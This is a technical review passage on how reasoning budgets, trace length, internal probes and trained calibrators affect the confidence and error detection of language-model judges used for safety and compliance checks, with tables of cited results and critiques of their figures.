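Hiremath and Hiremath tested their lock-in model on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall. They varied the reasoning budget by instructing Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, write two or three sentences, work step by step, or try several approaches and check its work. It then stated its confidence from 0 to 1. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model only without reasoning, so all the evidence about budgets comes from the 8-billion-parameter model.

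Average confidence in this table is calculated by adding the reported gap to the reported accuracy:

| Budget | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns can't both be right. ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so it is never smaller than the overall gap:

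$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Without reasoning, the ECE should be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. The figures are inconsistent at the other three budgets too. Averaging over the three runs doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the inequality holds for each run. Either some of the numbers are wrong or the two columns describe different sets of answers. The paper's statement that the gap exceeds 0.25 at every budget is also false, though only narrowly, at the light and heavy budgets.

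ECE and the gap were both best at the heavy budget, which does not fit the claim in the paper's title that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.104 at the light budget to 0.015 at the heavy one, and the gap at the heavy budget was half of what it was without reasoning. The worst budget was different for the two measures. Confidence was close to its ceiling from the start, so accuracy had much more room to rise.

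Only 574 of the 1,368 responses across both models contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident. Each budget had only roughly 40 to 50 usable responses, so the experiment would be weak evidence even if its figures agreed.

### Budget experiments on judges

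No published study appears to vary the reasoning budget of a text-based safety or policy judge and report its calibration at each level. The closest study is *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks decisions about images, video and audio, such as whether a meme is hateful or a generated video matches its prompt. For 13 models, the researchers generated one reasoning trace per question, stopped it at 2,048 tokens and cut it shorter for smaller budgets. They then read the probability of each answer.

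On images, reasoning made all 13 models more accurate but worsened the Brier score of 10. On video, it worsened the score of 12. The most likely reason, as with GPT-4o's explanations on MT-Bench, is that confidence rose faster than accuracy. But these results pool many kinds of decision. Of the 40 image tasks, only five concern safety and four concern judging, so reasoning could have improved the Brier score on those nine even where it worsened the overall score.

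Several studies vary a judge's reasoning budget but score only its verdicts. In *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists every rule that a conversation violates. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to extra high made little difference when each rule stood alone. It helped mainly when rules had exceptions and conditions, or when the policy used an invented framework. This supports Na's expectation that reasoning helps most with policies whose rules depend on each other.

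The effect of extra reasoning effort also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs twice, using about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof in one condition and about 10,400 in the other. Gemini agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time in both conditions. Ten verdicts changed, but the gains and losses in agreement cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at extra-high effort.

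For ordinary safety classification, a very short reasoning trace may be enough. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained judges on traces of different lengths and found that a single sentence, about 15 tokens, worked about as well as a full trace. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) used a judge that reasons in internal numerical steps instead of words. Its F1 rose from 80.9% with no steps to 83.8% with six.

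Whether a model reasons at all can also matter more than how long it reasons. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested four models on problems with a constraint and versions with the constraint removed. With a budget of 256 tokens, the models got at most 22% of the altered versions right, because they tended to answer as if the constraint still applied. With reasoning, an index of this bias rose from 0.28 to 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.03 to 0.57 for GPT-5.4. Raising the budget as high as 16,384 tokens changed the index by no more than 0.05. The study did not test compliance verdicts, but a judge with the same bias would report violations of rules that no longer apply, and a shorter reasoning budget would do little to prevent this.

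## How reasoning length goes with case difficulty and stated confidence

When nobody sets a budget, a reasoning model writes more on some cases than on others. An operator can count the tokens without access to token probabilities or a change to the prompt, and so might treat a long trace as a warning that the verdict is doubtful. These observations can show whether long traces tend to end in errors and whether stated confidence is lower when they do, but unlike the budget experiments, they can't show what length causes. Almost all the evidence comes from question answering.

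### Long traces on science questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model: those trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces, and those also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each model could write up to 32,000 tokens before giving its answer and a confidence level. To study reasoning length, the researchers used 198 difficult science questions from GPQA and 1,500 from SuperGPQA.

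Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower when reasoning traces were longer, and confidence fell most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Calibration error showed no trend for traces shorter than 10,000 tokens. For longer traces, it rose modestly in the smaller models but stayed lower in R1, probably because R1's confidence fell further.

A flat calibration error means that confidence and accuracy fell by about the same amount. For example, a model that is 90% confident and 75% accurate after short traces, and 75% confident and 60% accurate after long ones, is overconfident by 15 points in both cases. The rise in calibration error above 10,000 tokens suggests that the smaller models' accuracy kept falling, and fell faster than their confidence.

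Here are the overall results for the larger models:

| Model | Type | GPQA: ECE | SuperGPQA: accuracy | SuperGPQA: ECE | SuperGPQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | ordinary | 0.411 | 31.2% | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-32B | imitation | 0.217 | 48.1% | 0.352 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| Skywork-32B | reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 50.4% | 0.298 | 0.665 | 0.624 |
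| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 0.354 | 39.3% | 0.427 | 0.645 | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning | 0.082 | 60.3% | 0.160 | 0.657 | 0.324 |

The two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models seem to be better calibrated on SuperGPQA only because they get more answers right. Skywork is 19 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but its calibration error is 15 points lower. If both models are overconfident throughout, Skywork's average confidence must be about 4 points higher. R1 is also more accurate than V3, but under the same assumption its average confidence is about 6 points lower.

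The reasoning models' confidence was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on GPQA, but barely better on SuperGPQA. The SuperGPQA result is a partial exception to Yoon and colleagues' finding that better ranking is the most robust benefit of long reasoning.

The smaller reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. On two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, while the reasoning models R1-Distill-32B and Skywork left 76 and 63. The reasoning models got less than 4% of the extra questions they answered right. A judge trained in this way might seldom refer a case to a reviewer, although that is an inference from factual questions.

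### When the pooled figures mislead

The link between length and accuracy can come entirely from the mix of cases. Suppose a judge decides 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones:

| Cases | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 traces, 94% right | 10 traces, 96% right |
| Hard | 10 traces, 60% right | 90 traces, 70% right |
| All | 100 traces, 90.6% right | 100 traces, 72.6% right |

Long traces are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard cases, but 18 points less accurate overall because most of them come from hard cases. If each column had equal numbers of easy and hard cases, short traces would be right 77% of the time and long ones 83%. An operator who saw only the bottom row might limit the judge to short traces. If the differences within each group are caused by longer reasoning, this would reduce correct verdicts from about 163 to 154.

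Trace length would still help the operator find errors. The judge makes about 37 errors, and 27 of them follow long traces, so reviewing only the long traces would catch about three-quarters of the errors. Treating a short trace as a sign of confidence gives an AUROC of 0.65 over all 200 cases, but within each group the AUROC is about 0.48, slightly worse than chance. A signal that only identifies hard cases can therefore be useful for choosing which verdicts to review but misleading as a guide to how much the judge should reason.

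Real maths problems don't follow this example exactly. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared answers to the same problem, which keeps difficulty constant. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 each answered 150 problems ten times. When a model answered a problem correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, the traces for its wrong answers were longer, by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Differences in difficulty alone can't explain that gap. But the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that has made a mistake may keep writing when its steps don't lead to a plausible answer.

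### Trace length as a confidence score

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether length could replace stated confidence. They took four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B and gave them 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, covering medicine, science, general knowledge and other subjects. They then measured how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones, treating shorter traces as more confident. These are the average AUROC figures when the prompt asked for a confidence level from 0 to 100:

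| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary model) | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |

In the reasoning models, trace length ranked answers nearly as well as stated confidence did. The researchers rescaled each signal to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then added the two. The sum beat both individual signals in roughly nine out of ten comparisons. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter traces were more often right, so length added information beyond its stated confidence.

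Reasoning length also worked when the prompt didn't ask for confidence. For OpenThinker2, the average AUROC of length was 0.738 with the confidence prompt and 0.735 with a prompt that asked only for the answer. An operator could therefore use length with an existing judge prompt if the provider reports how many reasoning tokens the model used.

To check for the confounding in the example above, Devic and colleagues gave OpenThinker2 10,000 maths questions that another language model had sorted by difficulty. Within each level, both length and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, though less reliably on the hardest questions. But the levels are a rough measure, and questions at the same level may still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2.

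### What training does to the signal

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes useful only after reasoning training, but the contrast looks less sharp under a different prompt. When they asked for the five most likely answers with a confidence level for each, length had an average AUROC of 0.631 in the ordinary model and 0.651 in R1-Distill.

The researchers also considered whether the training method itself produces long wrong answers. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, divides each response's reward signal by its length. A long wrong answer then receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the model to write more when it is wrong. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with a variant that doesn't divide by length. Length had an average AUROC of 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after the variant.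 The length signal doesn't depend on this flaw in GRPO, but the gain was only about 3 points. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and 0.569 with the variant.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that reasoning training is necessary for length to be informative. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with open-ended answers, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning set-ups and 0.878 in four without reasoning. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the type of question. On open-ended maths, where response length varies widely, AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798, which includes the averages that Devic and colleagues reported. A compliance verdict also has a fixed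 set of options, so the lower range is probably the better guide for an operator.

In all eight of Althoubi's set-ups, length also ranked answers less accurately on the other test sets than on MATH-500, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220. *SELFDOUBT* describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models. An operator who finds that long traces predict errors under one policy would therefore have to check this again for another policy or model.

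Trace length may predict errors because longer traces contain more expressions of doubt. Devic and colleagues counted words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued in a different direction. These counts predicted errors about as well as length did. But a longer trace has more room for such words. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could explain, the count's AUROC for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 0.807 to 0.474. The wording may carry some information of its own on other tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that, after controlling for length, wrong traces contained more hedges per 1,000 characters on one of the two tasks in its trace analysis, with no clear difference on the other.

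Even when reasoning length is strongly related to correctness on average, it is a poor guide to whether a single verdict is right. Across three models and four test sets, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. But the two distributions overlapped substantially, and many long traces ended in right answers.

### Four ways in which a compliance case can be hard

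"Difficulty" can mean different things for a compliance judge:

- **Low accuracy.** The judge often gets cases of this kind wrong.
- **Disagreement.** Competent reviewers reach different verdicts on the same text.
- **A vague rule.** A ban on discounts, for example, may not say whether free shipping counts as one.
- **Many facts.** The verdict depends on several dates, items or exceptions, each of which is easy to check.

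A judge can reason at length because reviewers disagree about the case or because there are many facts to check, and these call for different levels of confidence. If reviewers are evenly divided, a judge predicting one reviewer's verdict should stay near 50% however long it reasons. If the case just has many facts, a judge that has checked them all should be confident despite its long trace. Treating a long trace as a sign of doubt would send both cases to a reviewer.

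These studies link length to only one of the four, low accuracy, and mainly for maths and exam-style questions. However, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found slightly better results after longer traces, or no clear relationship. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score was 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 for the longest. Finding causal relationships in a document is somewhat like checking a text for several violations, and a longer trace may be more thorough in such tasks, but applying this result to compliance checks is an inference.

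The closest data on compliance come from Davidson's *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025). He showed 1,854 people and six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of invented social-media posts and asked which post was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy based on X's. He made the decision harder by giving both posts the same slur, so that people and models had to consider the topic, the replies or other context.

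People took 31% longer when the slurs matched. The models' traces were also longer, by amounts ranging from 51% for Gemini to 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Because Davidson varied the posts himself, this is good evidence that a closer choice causes longer reasoning. Summaries of Gemini's traces also mentioned secondary details, such as replies and like counts, more often when the slurs matched.

Human response time and trace length were only weakly correlated for single decisions (0.15 to 0.19), but strongly correlated (0.85 to 0.93) after Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs. Averaging removes the differences between people and between posts that obscure the pattern. An operator could use average trace lengths to find the kinds of case that take a judge the most reasoning, but the length of a single trace would be a poor basis for deciding whether to review that case.

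The posts had no official right answers, and Davidson compared effort, but not confidence or errors. Decision time also doesn't measure disagreement between people, since everyone might hesitate and then make the same choice. The policy stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test vague wording. The earlier division of safety traces into deliberative and assessment-only doesn't fill this gap, because it describes their content, not their length.

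Longer reasoning may not reveal disagreement among reviewers. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how human reviewers would split over whether a text was hate speech, what emotion it expressed or which chatbot reply was more helpful. The models received the same guidelines as the reviewers. On texts where reviewers were closely divided, reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family predicted the split better than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer didn't reliably help. Ordinary models, however, did better in 70% of comparisons when the prompt asked them to reason first.

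Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may explain the reasoning models' weakness. They didn't test whether traces naturally became longer on disputed texts. Devic and colleagues found a related result on Folktexts, one of their ten datasets, in which the model predicts from census data whether a person's income is above a threshold. People with the same recorded characteristics can have different incomes, so no amount of reasoning can remove all the uncertainty. With the 0-to-100 prompt, length had an AUROC of 0.626 in ordinary Qwen2.5 and between 0.564 and 0.693 in the four reasoning models. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than length in all five models. For Skywork-OR1, adding length to stated confidence lowered AUROC from 0.728 to 0.691.

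If disputed compliance cases resemble these income predictions, an operator should rely more on stated confidence than on reasoning length. The two may differ, because the uncertainty in Folktexts comes from missing information about a person, while the uncertainty in a disputed case may come from doubt about what a rule means.

### Using direct confidence to decide when to reason

An operator can also estimate difficulty before the judge reasons. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had a model answer directly and measured its confidence $s$. If $s$ was at least equal to a threshold $\tau$, they kept the direct answer. Otherwise they ran the question again with reasoning:

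$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{direct answer} & \text{if } s\ge\tau\\ \text{answer after reasoning} & \text{if } s<\tau\end{cases}$$

They tried four measures of confidence: stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens (expressed as perplexity), the gap between the two most likely predictions, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. The seven test sets covered common sense, general knowledge, maths, science and logic, including questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers used a tenth of the data to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within 1 point of always reasoning. These are the results for one of the better measures for each model:

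| Model and measure | Accuracy, never reasoning | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy with the threshold | Questions that went to reasoning | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, gap between top two | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 65 of 483 |
| Qwen3-32B, probability of "True" | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% | 73.8% | 171 of 879 |
| Qwen3-8B, probability of "True" | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 87 of 1,265 |

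GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the tokens, so its reasoning on those questions would have averaged roughly 200 tokens, compared with 483 across all questions. High confidence in a direct answer therefore went with short reasoning, as one would expect if both reflect how easy the question is for the model.

On only 1.2% to 1.3% of questions, the threshold accepted a wrong direct answer that reasoning would have corrected. Its main failure was unnecessary reasoning. The direct answer was already right but the model reasoned anyway on 50.8% of questions for Qwen3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-32B and 26.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. In one case, Qwen correctly said that a used glass belongs in the dishwasher, but gave its answer only a 59% chance of being true and wrote out a reasoning trace to confirm it.

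If GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned only when its direct answer was wrong, it would have reasoned on 45.9% of questions and reached 85.0% accuracy. That is 5 points better than always reasoning, because reasoning sometimes replaces a right direct answer with a wrong one.

No measure worked well for every model. The gap between the top two predictions was among the best measures for GPT-OSS-20B but saved no tokens for either Qwen model at the chosen threshold. Using stated confidence, all three models reasoned on at least 98.9% of questions, so it was practically useless for this purpose. On several question sets covering general knowledge, common sense and multi-step stories, the two larger models could cut tokens by 30% to 50% without losing accuracy. Few tokens could be saved on maths because direct answers were so often wrong.

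Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test compliance judges. The method might save more reasoning with a judge like DynaGuard, whose F1 on written policies was almost the same with and without reasoning, than with a model that needs reasoning to apply the rules. An operator would also need to set the confidence threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, a direct verdict of "compliant" should require more confidence than one of "violation".

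A judge that reasons only on doubtful cases also produces two kinds of confidence score. Scores given without reasoning come from cases where the judge was already confident, while scores given after reasoning come from the harder cases and tend toward the extremes. A score of 0.95 may therefore correspond to different error rates in the two groups, so the operator would have to check each group separately against labelled cases.

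## Recovering uncertainty after the judge has reasoned

Even when a judge reports 99% confidence after every trace, its internal state, the wording of the trace, or tiny differences between scores close to 100% may help identify which verdicts are wrong.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) looked for uncertainty in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model got 63.0% of answers right on HotpotQA questions, many with supporting paragraphs removed. The probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, so that probability must have averaged about 99%. Yet it had an AUROC of 0.72 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, better than two separate models trained to predict the errors (0.66 and 0.65). Because the probabilities were far too high but still usefully ordered, an operator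 could correct them with labelled examples.

On maths problems, the answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.52, while the models trained to predict errors from the questions and solutions reached 0.78. The text therefore contained information about errors that the token probabilities lacked. Both results suggest that reasoning mostly hides uncertainty. However, Damani and colleagues didn't measure how well the model's confidence ranked its answers before it reasoned, so reasoning could still have removed some information.

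Lowering the confidence isn't enough to recover uncertainty, because a score that always equals the average accuracy is calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple classifier that Damani and colleagues tried on the model's last layer came close to such a constant score. On HotpotQA its ECE was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55 and its Brier score was 0.24. Reporting 63% confidence for every answer would have given a slightly better Brier score of 0.233.

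### Reading confidence from the judge's internal state

Radharapu and colleagues trained a similar classifier, called a linear probe, on judges that compare two answers. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. The method has five steps:

1. The judge writes a reasoning trace and gives its verdict. The prompt tells it to express any doubts in the trace.
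2. The researchers take the hidden state $h$ of the last token from a middle layer, such as layer 32 in Llama 70B. This state depends on everything the judge has read and written.
3. They label the verdict $y=1$ if it is right and $y=0$ if it is wrong.
4. They choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\hat y = w^\top h + b$ has the lowest average squared distance from $y$. This distance is the Brier score.
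5. For a new case, the same formula gives the confidence, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The training set had 4,000 verdicts, half about which answer was correct and half about which answer people preferred. The judge doesn't change, and each new case needs only one run.

The table compares the probe with stated confidence and with vote share over ten runs. The figures are Kuiper statistics, which measure calibration error without bins, so lower is better.

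| Judge and test set | Probe | Stated confidence | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.017 | 0.135 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.020 | 0.107 | 0.132 |
| Llama 70B, precise instructions | 0.016 | 0.157 | 0.224 |
| Qwen 32B, precise instructions | 0.060 | 0.174 | 0.074 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.062 | 0.152 | 0.231 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.205 |
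| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.033 |

PPE Correctness covers maths, science, coding, general knowledge and precise instructions. The instruction cases are the closest to rule compliance, because the better answer is the one that follows the stated requirements. The probe's training data included cases of this kind, but none from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

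The probe's confidence varies with the judge's accuracy on each task. Qwen 32B was right in 95.6% of maths cases and 67.3% of coding cases, and the probe's ECE was below 0.04 on both. A constant confidence would be wrong by at least 14 points on one of them. The probe is worse at identifying individual errors. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 32B, 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.52 for Llama 8B. Using the probe to choose which of Llama 70B's verdicts to review would be only slightly better than choosing at random, even though its confidence scores are fairly well calibrated.

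The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from 4,000 labels and the other two methods used none. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, gave the methods they compared the same labels. Their judge answers without writing reasoning, and they read its confidence either from a trained layer on top of the last hidden state or from the token probabilities of the same base model. After the same two-parameter correction, the ECE was 0.074 for the trained layer and 0.141 for token probabilities. About 100 labels were enough for that correction, although training the layer took other data. This supports the idea that hidden states contain more usable information than token probabilities, but only for direct verdicts, and the evidence comes from the company that built the judge.

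### Vote share and hedging

Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty that a single reasoned run hides, but vote share gave mixed results on these judges. Radharapu and colleagues found that vote share made Qwen judges underconfident and Llama judges overconfident. The overconfidence fits the earlier concern that a judge may repeat the same mistake in every run.

The Qwen figures are hard to explain. On maths, Qwen 32B's vote share had an ECE of 0.295, although the judge was right 95.6% of the time when the prompt asked for its confidence. If the repeated runs were that accurate, they would nearly always agree, and the ECE could be no higher than about 0.13. Either the repeated runs were much less accurate, or the researchers counted ties and unreadable outputs as disagreement. Vote share might be better calibrated for Qwen than these results suggest.

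Both vote share and stated confidence beat the probe for most judges on RewardBench, an easier test. The probe for J1-Llama-8B, a judge trained to reason, had an ECE of 0.190 there. Radharapu and colleagues attribute such errors to excessive caution, which would put the probe's average confidence near 65% while the judge was right 84.4% of the time. The judge had been right in 54% to 72% of cases on the probe's training sets, so the probe seems to have carried over confidence suited to harder cases. Agnihotri and Kapoor found the opposite error, overconfidence, on hard maths problems, where their judge's average confidence was 28% and 17% of the answers were right. An operator would need labelled cases from the judge's own workload to correct either error.

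Radharapu and colleagues argue that a cautious score suits safety-critical work. Such a score would send more cases to review at a given threshold, but it wouldn't help a reviewer with a fixed amount of time find more errors, because that depends on how the cases are ranked.

They also tested whether a judge's stated confidence improves when the prompt tells it to express doubt in its trace. When judges gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the Kuiper statistic, which measures calibration error, fell from 0.178 to 0.145 for Llama 70B and from 0.203 to 0.143 for Llama 8B. It also fell for the larger of two J1 judges but rose from 0.171 to 0.185 for the smaller one. This mostly agrees with the earlier finding that removing hedges from a trace makes a model overconfident. However, the hedging may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt with hedging also asked how likely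 the answer was to be correct, while the other prompt asked how confident the judge was.

### Confidence from the steps of the trace

Many operators can't read a judge's hidden states. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) use only the judge's written analysis. They work at Indeed, a job-search company where a language model writes texts about candidates and vacancies, and a judge checks those texts against rubrics.

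The prompt tells the judge to list the claims in the text, compare each with the source document, and combine the results into a verdict. For example, the judge might check a claim that a candidate has five years of Python experience against the résumé. VERDI then measures three things:

- **Step-verdict alignment:** the share of steps whose conclusions support the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims that point in the majority direction.
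- **Evidence grounding:** how much of the quoted evidence really appears in the source.

It adds four simpler measures: the length of the analysis and its counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts turns all seven measures into a confidence score without running the judge again.

Qi and colleagues developed VERDI partly because token confidence failed on public test sets. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its output in JSON, the probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. That probability had an AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval, where the judge checks summaries against news articles, and close to 0.5 on two fact-checking sets. VERDI's AUROC was between 0.717 and 0.910 on the three sets.

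Token confidence had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.494 for the three Qwen3.5 judges, which were run with their built-in thinking mode off. In four of six combinations of judge and test set, the average probability was higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

These saturated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval. A constant score would give 0.5, so they weren't constant there, although Qi and colleagues describe them as essentially constant. Someone with labelled examples could reverse the ranking and get 0.629. Reversing it for the largest Qwen3.5 judge on SummEval would give 0.675, better than VERDI's 0.637. Part of VERDI's advantage over the token-confidence baseline comes from the labels it learned from, which the baseline did not have.

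It's also uncertain whether reasoning caused the saturation. Qi and colleagues say the verdict comes at the end of the analysis, but their sample prompt asks for "final_answer and analysis as JSON". A judge that followed that order would give its verdict before its analysis.

### VERDI on a company's own rubrics

The production test is the closest of these experiments to rule compliance, because the judge reads one text and decides whether it meets a written standard. People had labelled about 476 texts per rubric. These are the AUROC figures for GPT-4.1-mini:

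| What the rubric checks | Token confidence | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text makes factual claims about the candidate | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Those claims match the source | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Job details match the source | 0.706 | n/a | 0.915 |
| The skills mentioned are relevant | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| The text is logically plausible | 0.905 | n/a | 0.905 |
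| The grammar is correct | 0.995 | n/a | 1.000 |
| The text doesn't overpromise | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI does best on the three rubrics that involve checking content against a source or judging its relevance. For overpromising, which depends more on tone, it ranks verdicts slightly worse than chance. Token confidence works much better here than on the public sets, so operators have reason to test it on their own rubrics before dismissing it.

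The 0.915 for job details warrants some caution. When Qi and colleagues split this check into steps, the judge's agreement with the labels dropped from 95.6% to 82.1%. They attribute the drop to outdated labels and report that VERDI assigned low confidence to the disputed verdicts. But if the labels were outdated, many of those verdicts were right and should not have received low confidence.

For GPT-5.4-mini, which provided no token probabilities in these tests, the operator could catch 71% to 88% of the errors on three rubrics by reviewing about 18% to 23% of the verdicts. Expected calibration error across six rubrics ranged from 0.021 to 0.115, and was highest on the rubric where the judge was right 99.6% of the time. A judge with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.4 percentage points on average, so nearly all of this calibration error must be underconfidence, although Qi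 and colleagues call it overconfidence.

A design problem in VERDI could matter more for compliance. In one of the paper's examples, a text makes two claims that match the résumé and one that the model invented. One invented claim is enough to fail the text under the rubric, but VERDI treats the two correct claims as evidence against that verdict and assigns only moderate confidence. If a policy has ten rules and a text clearly breaks one of them, nine of the judge's ten checks would count against a correct verdict.

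The three measures of consistency and evidence also contribute less than the method's name suggests. On GPT-4.1-mini's production verdicts, the four simple measures alone had an AUROC of 0.843, slightly above the 0.832 for all seven. Consistency checks can't detect errors in a consistent argument. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, one of the fact-checking sets, at least 80% of the steps supported the wrong verdict.

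### A second model that checks the trace

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, use a second model to estimate the judge's confidence. The researchers, at the security company CrowdStrike, trained a 30-billion-parameter judge to classify alerts from Windows computers as malicious or benign. They explain that its reasoning traces end with sentences such as "the detection is malicious", after which the judge gives the matching label a probability close to 1, whether the label is right or wrong. This is the same mechanism as implicit answer conditioning. Their main results don't test the judge's own label probability as a confidence score, so it is unclear how much the reasoning degrades that score.

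To replace that score, they trained a second copy of the base model as a calibrator. It reads the alert, the trace and the label, then writes "correct" or "incorrect". The probability it assigns to "correct" is used as the confidence. Its training examples came from running the judge four times on each of 388,336 labelled alerts.

Analysts wanted 98% of the alerts closed automatically to be benign and 99% of those prioritized as malicious to be malicious. The researchers used earlier data to set thresholds for these targets, along with looser "medium" thresholds. The table shows results for alerts from a later week. The direct judge had learned to give only a label.

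| Judge and threshold | Benign: precision | Benign: recall | Malicious: precision | Malicious: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, high | 98.3% | 21.8% | 98.3% | 34.7% |
| Direct, medium | 89.2% | 75.6% | 98.1% | 45.7% |
| Reasoning with calibrator, high | 90.8% | 64.8% | 98.9% | 53.0% |

At the high threshold, the reasoning system gained 43 points in benign recall, which Khanna and colleagues emphasize, but its precision dropped to 90.8%. About nine in every 100 alerts it closed would therefore have been malicious, instead of the intended two. At its medium threshold, the direct judge had nearly the same precision, and its benign recall was 11 points higher. The gain on malicious alerts is more convincing because the reasoning system had higher precision and recall than the direct judge at either threshold.

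The experiment shows that the calibrator needs training. When an untrained model did the same job, its scores clustered around 0.73 and no benign alerts cleared the high threshold. Khanna and colleagues think the trained calibrator succeeded because it read the trace, but they didn't test a calibrator that saw only the alert and the label, so we can't tell how much uncertainty it recovered from the reasoning and how much it learned from the alerts themselves.

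### Training the judge to report its own uncertainty

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for the squared error of its stated confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

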